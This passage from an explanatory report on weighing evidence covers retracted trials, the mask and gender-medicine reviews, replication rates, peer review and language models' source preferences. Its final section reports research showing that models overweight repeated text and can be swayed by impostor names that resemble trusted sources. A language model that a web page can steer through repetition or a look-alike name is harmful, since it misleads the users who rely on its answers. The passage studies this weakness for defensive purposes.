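| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5–17.9% |

These percentages cover only meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, so the 8% figure doesn't apply to meta-analyses in general. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. Results for harms changed direction more often than results for benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which is another reason for an assistant to be careful about repeating that a drug is safe.

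One example in Xu and colleagues involves droperidol, a drug for nausea after surgery. A 2006 review pooled eight trials on whether it causes dizziness, and all eight turned out to be retracted. A 2014 guideline cited that review in stating that the safety of anti-nausea drugs was well established. Altogether, Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from reviews whose conclusions were substantially altered by retracted trials.

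The percentages probably overstate the damage from false data, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can shift the result. The direction of the result changed in 8.5% of analyses where the retractions involved data problems and in 8.0% where they did not. If false data were the main reason for the changes, the gap would probably be wider. Researchers could measure the effect of simply having less data by removing sound trials of the same size.

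Reviewers deserve some of the blame. In 38% of the reviews, at least one of the trials had already been retracted before the review came out, so a check would have found it. The other reviewers could not have known, because the retractions came later. A quarter of the retractions came more than seven years after the trial, and a published rating doesn't change automatically when a trial it relies on is retracted. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. An assistant that looks up the status of the trials when a user asks could find retractions that the review's raters didn't know about.

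### Masks

In January 2023 Cochrane published an update of Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues' *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023), and many commentators said it showed that masks don't work. By March, the review was in a Florida committee's reading pack for a discussion of masks for schoolchildren, according to the agenda (Florida Department of Health, 2023).

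Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that interpretation "inaccurate and misleading" in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). The trials had tested programmes that encouraged people to wear masks. She said the results were inconclusive and that the review could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk. In the trial with the most weight on community masking, 42.3% of the people encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% of the others.

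Suppose, for example, that a mask cuts the wearer's risk by 30% and does nothing for anyone else. The risk in the encouraged group would be 1 − 0.423 × 0.30, or 87% of the risk without masks, and in the other group it would be 96%. The relative risk between the groups would be 0.91. For illness resembling flu or covid-19, the review's pooled estimate was 0.95, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09, which is easily compatible with a mask that good. If all the trials had the same adherence, even a mask that halved the wearer's risk would only just bring the relative risk to the lower edge of the interval.

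Most of the fault lay with people who used evidence about one question to answer another. A health minister deciding whether to run a mask campaign needs to know what happens when many people ignore it. Someone who will definitely wear a good mask on a crowded train needs to know how well it will protect her, and the trials are only indirect evidence about that.

However, the review's wording made the mistake easy to make. Its abstract stated, with moderate certainty, that *wearing* masks in the community probably makes little or no difference. That is hard to reconcile with "inconclusive", and it doesn't mention encouragement. Soares-Weiser apologised for similar wording in the plain-language summary and said that Cochrane was working with the authors to change it. In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking a change because it had decided that new wording would not affect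 the review's scientific integrity. An assistant that summarises the abstract will therefore still be working from the ambiguous wording.

### Youth gender medicine

Some young people with gender dysphoria, which is distress about a mismatch between their body and their gender identity, take drugs that delay puberty or hormones that change their bodies. *Gender-affirming hormone therapy for individuals with gender dysphoria below 26 years* (Miroshnychenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on hormones, and the same team at McMaster University in Canada also reviewed the evidence on puberty blockers. According to BMJ Group's *Syntheses of available evidence suggest it's impossible to determine pros or cons*, the evidence was too uncertain to show conclusively whether either treatment helps or harms.

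People who favour restrictions cite such ratings as a central reason. The US health department's review, HHS (2025), lists both a lack of reliable evidence of benefit and concerns about the risks of treatment. Reality's Last Stand's *Gender Medicine's Hall of Mirrors* points out that systematic reviews, which it calls the highest tier of evidence, reached the same conclusion in Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom. When the US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in 2025, Justice Clarence Thomas cited the McMaster review of puberty blockers in a concurring opinion, according to Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?*. After its own evidence reviews, England's health service proposed to stop offering hormones to under-18s. The campaign group TransActual (2026) opposes the plan.

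In August 2025 Gordon Guyatt and four McMaster colleagues objected publicly, calling it "profoundly misguided" to treat care as bad because the evidence for it is uncertain. They said it was unconscionable to forbid clinicians to provide gender-affirming care, and argued that patients' own values should count for more when the evidence is weak. *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*, by the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, quotes their statement at length. Guyatt told Mother Jones that the evidence in this field is "not different from most of medicine". The magazine cites two studies in which only about a tenth of treatments or recommendations had high-quality support, so banning all treatments with low ratings would rule out much of what doctors do.

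Not all the reviewers agreed with him. Steven Montante, a surgeon and co-author who didn't sign, told UnHerd he wasn't sure Guyatt had the authority to dictate how others use the work. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, which had funded the reviews and is sceptical of the treatments, told Mother Jones that the McMaster researchers themselves may have overstepped the boundaries of evidence-based medicine. City Journal argued that the statement gives too much weight to autonomy and too little to doing no harm.

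Neither a ban nor open access follows from a low rating. A ban requires a further premise, perhaps that doctors should not give minors drugs with lasting effects until someone has shown a benefit. Many people find that reasonable, and regulators apply something like it to new drugs, but it is a view about who should bear the burden of proof. On the other side, the McMaster researchers rely on a view about autonomy, which is more contentious for a 13-year-old than for an adult. The alternatives need a rating too. Meyerowitz-Katz argues that talking therapy for gender dysphoria is supported by even less evidence, and if every option rates low, the ratings don't help anyone choose among them. Supporters of a ban would have a better case within GRADE if serious harms were well established and the benefits doubtful, but the McMaster reviews found the harms uncertain too.

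Overconfident advice has come from the other direction too. Guyatt has repeatedly criticised the World Professional Association for Transgender Health and the Endocrine Society for writing "we recommend" when the evidence was low-quality. Under GRADE, such evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, and Australia has just issued one. Wisbey (2026), in *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth*, reports that interim national advice would let under-18s who have started puberty take blockers if clinicians assess them as suitable and the young person, parents and clinicians decide together. The NHMRC, which wrote the advice using GRADE, is consulting on it until January 2027. Queensland has paused hormone treatment for under-18s, and the Northern Territory has stopped paying for it.

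Little is wrong with the scheme here except its vocabulary. A methodologist reads "low" as describing the studies, but a parent may think it describes the treatment or the doctors who offer it.

### Four meanings of "no evidence"

The phrase "no evidence" causes similar trouble, because people use it for situations that call for quite different responses.

| What the speaker may mean | Example | Clearer wording |
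|---|---|---|
| Nobody has studied it | Droperidol and dizziness, with the eight retracted trials gone from the review | "The review has no usable trials of this" |
| Studies found no clear difference but could have missed an important one | Ivermectin and deaths outside hospital: relative risk 0.88, interval 0.55 to 1.42 | "The trials can't tell us" |
| Studies are good enough to rule out an important effect | A supplement that leads to between 2 fewer and 2 more emergency visits per 1,000 people | "It makes little or no difference" |
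| Some studies suggest an effect, but the speaker doesn't trust them | Puberty blockers and mental health | "Weak studies suggest a benefit" |

Only the third row describes a finding that the treatment doesn't work. Researchers often write "no evidence" when a result falls short of statistical significance. Such a result may belong in the second row, and a reader who takes the phrase in the third sense would then be misled. The phrase is even more dangerous when it reassures. A doctor who looked only at that review could truthfully say there was "no evidence" that droperidol causes dizziness, because the review had no usable trials left.

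An assistant can usually tell the second meaning from the third by comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter to the user. If it copies the phrase from an abstract without checking the interval, the phrase remains ambiguous.

### Questions that a clinical ranking can't grade

Core GRADE covers comparisons between treatments, but people ask assistants about many other things. Even in medicine, a trial is the wrong way to find out how many people have migraine. A well-run survey would do much better, even though it has no treatment or comparison group.

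Historians mostly study events that happened once. There are no controlled trials to show whether a medieval king ordered a murder, so every surviving document would rank roughly as a case report on a clinical evidence pyramid. Historians ask who wrote each account, how soon afterwards, and whether one chronicler copied another. Fifty chronicles that all copy the same source may be weaker evidence than one record of a payment to the murderer.

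In mathematics, the number of confirming cases can be almost irrelevant. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds for every limit up to 906,150,256, a larger sample than any clinical trial has had, but fails at the next one. A correct proof, however, settles a question by itself, even if its author has no standing and nobody repeats the work.

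Law also has a formal hierarchy, but it ranks sources by authority. A ruling from a country's highest court binds the courts below it even if most scholars think the reasoning is poor, and it may carry no weight in another country. Pooling cases would also be a mistake. If a tenant asks whether she can withhold rent, a statute passed last month can override a hundred earlier judgments to the contrary.

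OpenEvidence's software uses a "U" for questions like these, but its users are clinicians, who probably ask fewer of them than the users of a general assistant do. A general assistant that put a clinical grade on every answer would either have to write "no grade possible" much of the time or mark a valid proof as low-certainty evidence because it contains no trials.

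## What do peer review and prestige tell us about a finding?

When no clinical grade fits a question, an assistant can still consider whether a source was peer reviewed, how highly its journal ranks, how often other researchers cite it, and who wrote it. These credential proxies are easy to collect because software can read them from a database without opening the paper. People who have little time to judge research use them too. In *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* (2026), 57% of researchers on grant and hiring committees reported using a journal's reputation and impact factor to judge credibility. The impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year.

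A proxy for quality, such as peer review or prestige, deserves weight only if sound papers have it more often than unsound ones. Researchers can test that by repeating published studies and seeing which results hold up.

### Repeating published social science

The largest test so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, a US defence research agency, paid for the programme, and 865 researchers took part. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in well-known journals between 2009 and 2018. Each claim was tested on new data or on existing data that the original researchers had not used.

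Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, with an interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. A claim counted as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. For another 40.4% of papers, the new results showed no clear effect, and for 9.7% they showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means the typical share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is the correlation squared, fell from about 6% to 1%.

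Effects would shrink on replication even if every researcher were honest and careful. The median original sample was 206, and a correlation in a sample that size must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size can get a significant result only by overestimating it. Journals mostly publish significant results. When the SCORE team collected every claim from 200 papers, about 90% were significant.

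A replication can also miss a real effect. The median replication had a sample of 545, which would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25 but would detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. The 49.3% replication rate is therefore not the share of claims that are true. Some claims that failed to replicate are probably true, with smaller effects than reported, and some that replicated may be false, because the original and the replication can share a confounder or a faulty measure, just as several open-label trials can share a bias.

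The sample has limits too. Tyner and colleagues drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but teams started work on only 198 and finished 164, and the choice depended partly on cost and who was available. Psychology made up about a quarter of the eligible papers and over a third of those replicated. The study left out qualitative research, claims of no effect and everything published after 2018, and it can't show how well papers in obscure journals would replicate.

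### Thirteen ways to count a success

The 49.3% figure also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Measures can disagree about the same data. Suppose an original study had 206 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, and its replication had 545 and found 0.10.

| Measure of success | Imagined pair | SCORE papers that passed |
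|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled give a significant result | Pass: the pooled correlation is 0.14 | 75% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Pass | 49% |
| The replication's estimate lies inside the original's 95% interval | Fail: 0.10 is outside 0.12 to 0.37 | 39% |
| The original's estimate lies inside the replication's 95% interval | Fail: 0.25 is outside 0.02 to 0.18 | 29% |

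Pooling is lenient because it reuses the original result, which SCORE had picked for being positive. The interval measures are strict, and a replication that found a much larger effect than the original would also fail them.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied how these measures behave at the sample sizes typical of SCORE. The measures often couldn't show whether a finding had replicated, because one original study and one replication contain too little information. He then pooled the results of each pair using methods that correct for likely bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs gave evidence of an effect, but the pooled estimates were much closer to the replication results than to the original ones. An assistant summarising a typical paper of this kind therefore has more reason to doubt the size of the effect than its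 existence.

### Other fields and more famous journals

An earlier project repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results in 39% of them, according to The New York Times (2026). Replication rates in laboratory biology have been no better. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 high-impact papers. Of the positive effects, 40% replicated on at least three of five measures, and the median effect was 85% smaller than in the originals.

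Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, they report that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the experiments. If poorly documented experiments are also less reliable, the ones the team managed to repeat would make the field look more reliable than it is.

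In Brazil, a network of 56 laboratories repeated experiments from the country's biomedical papers, selecting them by laboratory technique, not fame. In 2025 it reported that 15% to 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria it used, and that the original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the replications. The ranges for Brazil and for the famous cancer papers overlap, but the two projects used different experiments and criteria, so comparing them can't show whether prestige made a difference.

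A project on social science in *Nature* and *Science* comes closer to a test of prestige. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes replication, says the project responded to the suggestion that high-profile results might be more reproducible because of the journals' high standards. According to Gizmodo, 13 of 21 studies from 2010 to 2015 replicated. That rate of 62% is higher than SCORE's 49%, but with only 21 studies the interval runs from about 41% to 79%. The result is too imprecise to show whether the two journals publish somewhat more reliable social science than others.

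### Repeating the analysis

Reproduction is a much easier test than replication, since it only requires the original data and analysis to give the published numbers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) ran this test for SCORE in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They began with 600 papers, and the original researchers made data available for only 24%. For another 38, the team could get the data elsewhere, such as from a public survey.

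Of the 143 papers the team re-analysed, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original p-values. The team therefore confirmed the numbers in about 105 of the 600 papers, and it couldn't check most of the others because data were missing.

Whether a paper's results could be reproduced depended heavily on what the original researchers had shared. In the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 91% of papers with both data and code reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% of those for which the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Part of that gap must come from papers that describe their methods too briefly for anyone to follow, and those papers aren't necessarily wrong. But if nobody can check a result, a user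 has little reason to care whether it is wrong or just poorly described.

Miske and colleagues also found higher reproducibility in journals that required researchers to share data. Field may explain some of this difference, because political science and economics share more data than other social sciences and also reproduced better. Even so, an assistant can use a journal's data policy, but not its rank, to judge whether anyone could check the paper.

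Sharing data doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the results. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of them from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, because they then also had to repeat steps such as excluding participants and constructing variables.

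Another SCORE study gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own reasonable methods. According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original effect size. Reviewers normally see only the analysis that the researchers chose to report.

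### Do signs of credibility agree?

Abatayo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found that passing one of these tests did not strongly predict passing the others, so an assistant can't treat credibility as a single quality with one convenient measure. The correlations among replication, reproduction and robustness to other analyses were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. One of these is probably inaccurate, because the teams chose claims for robustness testing partly according to whether those claims had been reproduced.

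Disciplines also ranked differently on replication and reproduction. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). These figures are uncertain, since SCORE replicated only 13 education papers, but they are a reason not to call either field "more credible" than the other. An economics paper may report its own data accurately and still describe a pattern that doesn't appear in other data.

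Abatayo and colleagues also compared the three tests with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.08 (range 0.01 to 0.55). If half of all papers carried some mark of quality and half of all papers replicated, a correlation this small would mean that 54% of marked papers replicated, compared with 46% of unmarked ones. In a sample of 164 papers, two unrelated measures would typically show a correlation of about 0.05 by chance.

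At 0.55, the top of the range, the same calculation gives 78% against 22%, so at least one comparison was informative. People who assessed the claims also predicted replication fairly well, with success rates of 76% and 78% in two SCORE projects. So there is some information about whether a claim will replicate, but the usual indicators capture little of it.

### Journal rank and citations

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined the two most common proxies. They used software to recalculate p-values in 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles and counted the errors that put a result on the wrong side of the significance threshold. They also measured how strongly the reported data supported each significant result, and collected 190 replication attempts, 80 of which succeeded.

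| | Errors in reported statistics | Strength of the evidence | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher impact factor | Fewer: from about 4 per 100 tests to just under 2 | Slightly weaker | Less likely, but the evidence is equivocal |
| More citations | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference | No clear difference |

The one result in favour of prestigious journals is modest. Nearly all the improvement in error rates came between impact factors of 0 and 2, so a journal with an impact factor of 10 had almost no advantage over one with 3.

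Dougherty and Horne report strong support for no relation between citations and replication, but their interval is less conclusive. Taken alone, their estimate implies that a paper with ten times as many citations has about 1.2 times the odds of replicating, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9 times, so a real but fairly small advantage is still possible. For 100 of the studies, they also had data on how often other researchers cited the first author and how prestigious the author's institution was, and neither predicted replication.

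These papers were also not typical. The replications came from 27 journals, almost all in psychology, and replicators had often chosen studies because they were interesting or easy to repeat. Results in other fields are similar but not identical. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, describe an analysis of clinical trials in which fewer than 1% met all ten quality criteria, and impact factor did not significantly predict how many a trial met. But *Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature* (2018) found a weak positive correlation, 0.22, between a study's quality score and its journal's impact factor. Much of the correlation came from blinding, which is an important part of study quality, but it was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

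Careful editing may make findings in prestigious journals more reliable, but a preference for surprising results may make them less so. Surprising claims need stronger evidence, yet Dougherty and Horne found that the evidence in high-impact journals was, if anything, slightly weaker. In the 100 replications with ratings of how surprising the original finding was, more surprising findings tended to replicate less often, although the evidence for that was equivocal too.

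Citation counts can also mislead an assistant that needs current information. *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, a blog post based on reading 2,578 papers, points out that most citations of retracted papers are still positive, and that they continue for decades. A high count may mean only that a claim became popular before anyone found the mistake. Experts' opinions of a paper also bear little relation to its later count. According to *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* (2024), chemists' judgements of which articles in a journal issue were most significant had a correlation of only 0.19 with citations 13 years later.

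### Experiments on peer review

Peer review usually means that an editor asks two or three specialists to read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. These reviewers volunteer their time and rarely repeat the analysis. To test what reviewers notice, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted errors, including nine major ones, into each of three papers and sent them to *The BMJ*'s reviewers. In their study, published in 2008, the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper. Training made only a small difference.

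Several reviewers should catch more errors than one. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of spotting any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would catch 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, of errors. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one specialist to see is usually hard for others too. Reviewers also can't find errors in data they never receive.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested the consistency of peer review by having two committees independently judge the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. That rate is worse than it sounds because the conference rejects most papers, so two committees would often agree by chance.

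Dougherty and Horne cite the organisers' estimate that the process was 60% arbitrary, on a scale where 0% means no arbitrary element and 78% means pure chance. The acceptance rate was about 22%, so if both committees had drawn lots, a paper accepted by one would have had a 78% chance of rejection by the other. At 60%, each committee would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The committees probably agreed about the worst submissions and a few of the best, and differed over a large group in between. A reader can learn very little from the acceptance of a paper in that group.

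A famous author's name can also affect the verdict. In an experiment published in 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 psychology articles by researchers at prestigious institutions, changed the authors' names, and resubmitted them to the journals that had already published them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, in many cases citing serious flaws in method. These rejections don't prove bias towards prestige, though people often cite them as proof. The journals rejected about 80% of everything they received, so rejecting articles at random at that rate would have produced about seven rejections out of nine. Peters and Ceci also had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under the original names.

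In a better-controlled experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague, and 534 did so. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some only the junior author's, and some neither.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
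| None | 48% |
| Junior researcher | 65% |

The reviewers had all read the same paper, so the name alone nearly tripled the rejection rate. Reviewers may be justified in treating a laureate's record as evidence of a paper's quality. But an assistant that gives one point for the journal and another for the famous author may be counting the name twice, since the name helped the paper get into the journal. If the language model behind the assistant is also biased toward prestige, the name may count a third time.

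### What a credential is worth

An assistant can use a likelihood ratio to decide how much a credential should change its confidence in a finding. Suppose that 60% of sound papers and 50% of unsound ones appear in journals with a "top journal" mark. These figures are illustrative, and no study has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.50, or 1.2. If 49% of all papers are sound, the odds that a given paper is sound are 0.49 ÷ 0.51, or 0.96 to 1. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 1.15 to 1, so the mark raises the probability that the paper is sound from 49% to about 54%.

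The absence of the mark matters about as much. Here 40% of sound papers and 50% of unsound ones lack it, so the ratio is 0.8 and the probability falls to about 43%. An assistant that hid every unmarked paper would discard many sound ones because of a ten-point difference.

| Illustrative evidence about a paper | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 49% |
| It lacks the "top journal" mark | 0.8 | 43% |
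| It has the mark | 1.2 | 54% |
| It has three independent marks, each as informative as the first | 1.2³ = 1.7 | 62% |
| It passes a check that 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones pass | 4 | 79% |

The fourth row gives prestige too much weight, because marks of prestige are rarely independent. A famous author gets into a top journal more easily, and papers in top journals attract more readers and so more citations. Three such marks might be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The last row could describe a careful check of the sample size, the comparison group and the data. This takes more work than looking up a journal's rank, but in this example it moves the probability about six times as much.

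### Reviewed and unreviewed claims

Defenders of peer review can fairly object that nearly all these studies compare papers that had already passed it. Height may barely predict scoring among professional basketball players, but few people would conclude that height doesn't matter, since most short players never reached the league. Similarly, journal rank might be almost useless for choosing between two published papers, while publication still separates research from the claims on a supplement seller's website.

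A hypothetical example shows how both could be true. Suppose a quarter of submitted claims are sound, and a journal accepts 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that a claim is sound from 25% to 50%. The 50% figure is close to the replication rate in SCORE, although replicating and being sound are not the same. A study of published papers alone could not detect this improvement from peer review.

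However, researchers whose papers are rejected usually try another journal. If they try up to five journals that have the same standards and decide independently, 99% of the sound papers will eventually be published, but so will 67% of the unsound ones. The ratio drops to about 1.5, and the probability that a published claim is sound is only 33%. Knowing that a particular journal accepted a paper can therefore be much better evidence than knowing only that it was peer-reviewed. Peer review alone is even weaker evidence if some journals accept almost anything.

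Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, allow a more direct comparison. In 2020 Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues checked what share of the details needed to judge a study appeared in biomedical preprints on bioRxiv and in journal articles. The journal articles reported about 5 percentage points more of these details. The difference between preprints and the later published versions of the same papers was also about 5 points.

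So review, or the revision that goes with it, appears to improve reporting a little. The comparison doesn't show whether the published results were more likely to be true, since a false result can be reported in full detail. It also can't settle the objection about unreviewed claims in general, because most researchers who post preprints expect reviewers to read the work soon, and many write with that in mind. The second comparison covers only preprints that a journal later published, so it leaves out those that reviewers kept from publication.

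An assistant has little reason to dismiss a preprint from an established research group just because no journal has published it, though it should tell the user that the paper is a preprint. It has more reason to be wary of a health claim on a shop's website, because the seller benefits if readers believe the claim and may not have described any study. In both cases, the assistant learns more by looking for the data and methods than by looking for the words "peer-reviewed". Critics found serious problems in the Elgazzar preprint on ivermectin by examining its raw data, which a journal's reviewers might never have asked to see.

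## Which sources do language models already favour?

An assistant with no formal grading scheme still has to choose between sources, and its model doesn't start out neutral, because it learned from text whose writers trusted some institutions and distrusted others. Researchers have found that a model can favour or discount a claim depending on the name attached to it, a tendency they call source preference. "Preference" here means only that the model's output shifts in a consistent direction when the name changes. A designer who decides against formal grades therefore still gets an unwritten ranking of sources.

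### Invented facts from invented sources

To isolate the effect of the source, researchers need claims that a model can't have learned in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented people, buildings, products and events in *Whose Facts Win?*. They made 7,440 pairs of small tables that differed in only one detail, such as a woman's nationality. They gave a model both tables and had it pick one of the two answers.

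They measured preference by how far the answer probabilities moved when sources were added. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute table A to a fictional town's civil registry and table B to a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. If the probability of A rises to 64%, the model has a 12-point preference for the registry in that case. Subtracting the first figure removes any leaning towards answer A that is unrelated to the sources. The researchers also showed each pair in reverse order, because an option's position can affect a model's choice.

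One study tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both types of individual. All 13 favoured a table with any source over a table with none. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's academic title, age or gender had little effect.

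The tables didn't show which answer was right, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. Eleven models still produced the same order of sources. An assistant built on a model that rarely chose the third option might give a user a single answer without mentioning that the sources disagreed.

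### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues then tested three ways of giving social media users, the weakest kind of source, an advantage in numbers over one government table.

| What the model saw on the other side | Average shift away from the government source | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the same table | 33.9 points | Social media |
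| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded strongly to repeated text and only slightly to a second source. Someone weighing evidence should give a second source much more weight than repetition. Favouring repetition is a serious weakness in an assistant that searches the web, where a supplement seller can post the same claim on 20 pages. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition, which helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

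Extra training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, on conflicts with and without a repeated table. They penalised it whenever its answer probabilities differed from those the original model produced without repetition, and weighted the penalty four times as heavily when a table was repeated. The training conflicts used only newspapers and named people as sources, and the test conflicts used only government sources and social media.

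The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over unattributed information.

These are good results for a small model in a simple test, but the method preserves the teacher's ranking, sensible or not. In this test, deleting duplicate tables would also have worked. On the real web, pages paraphrase one another, which makes it hard to tell copies from independent confirmation. A model that had learned to ignore all repetition could ignore a second study that independently found the same thing.

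### Familiar names on identical content

Real names let a model draw on what it knows about particular institutions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Mistral-Nemo. Each model compared two news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but different sources attached, and chose the better one. A model with no source preference would choose each source half the time.

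Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. In this respect they did better than a fixed list of top journals, because a medical journal has no special competence in computer vision. They also picked the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. But for papers in computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

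How a source is identified can also affect a model's choice. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one.

They also tested real news, using 3,855 events for which the website AllSides had collected one article each from the left, centre and right. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models often chose those articles instead, so much of what looked like a preference for left-wing content came from the names.

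### Newer models in real searches

Most of these models were small or dated by late 2026. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is more current. Its twelve models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, though not the most powerful assistants now available. The models searched the live web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scholarly papers, and chose among the results.

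The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas. The researchers also looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one of the two. When the item that met fewer requirements came from a favoured site and the other came from a disfavoured site, the model typically chose the one that met fewer 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so only 2% of the time. A paper that matched the request more closely was not necessarily sounder science.

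Sites can differ in other ways, such as how much their pages reveal, so the 68% can't all be due to names. To isolate the effect of names, Song and colleagues swapped the sources shown on pairs of results and changed nothing else. The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the newer models chose an item when it carried a favoured source instead of a disfavoured one.

| Model | Products | Hotels | Scholarly papers |
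|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 (could be chance) | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

If GPT-5.6-Luna always picked one of two papers, a 14-point difference would mean choosing the one with the favoured source about 57% of the time and the other 43%. That is a moderate effect for one choice, but an assistant makes many such choices when preparing an answer, and most of the models favour the same sites.

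Source preferences show no sign of disappearing as models improve. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, and Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models than in smaller ones. This may be because more capable models have learned more about each source's reputation.

Models may pick up such preferences during training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using examples in which one invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. After learning this pattern, the models chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good. How often a name appears in the training text seems to explain less. Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of text, and the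 counts did not match the models' rankings.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

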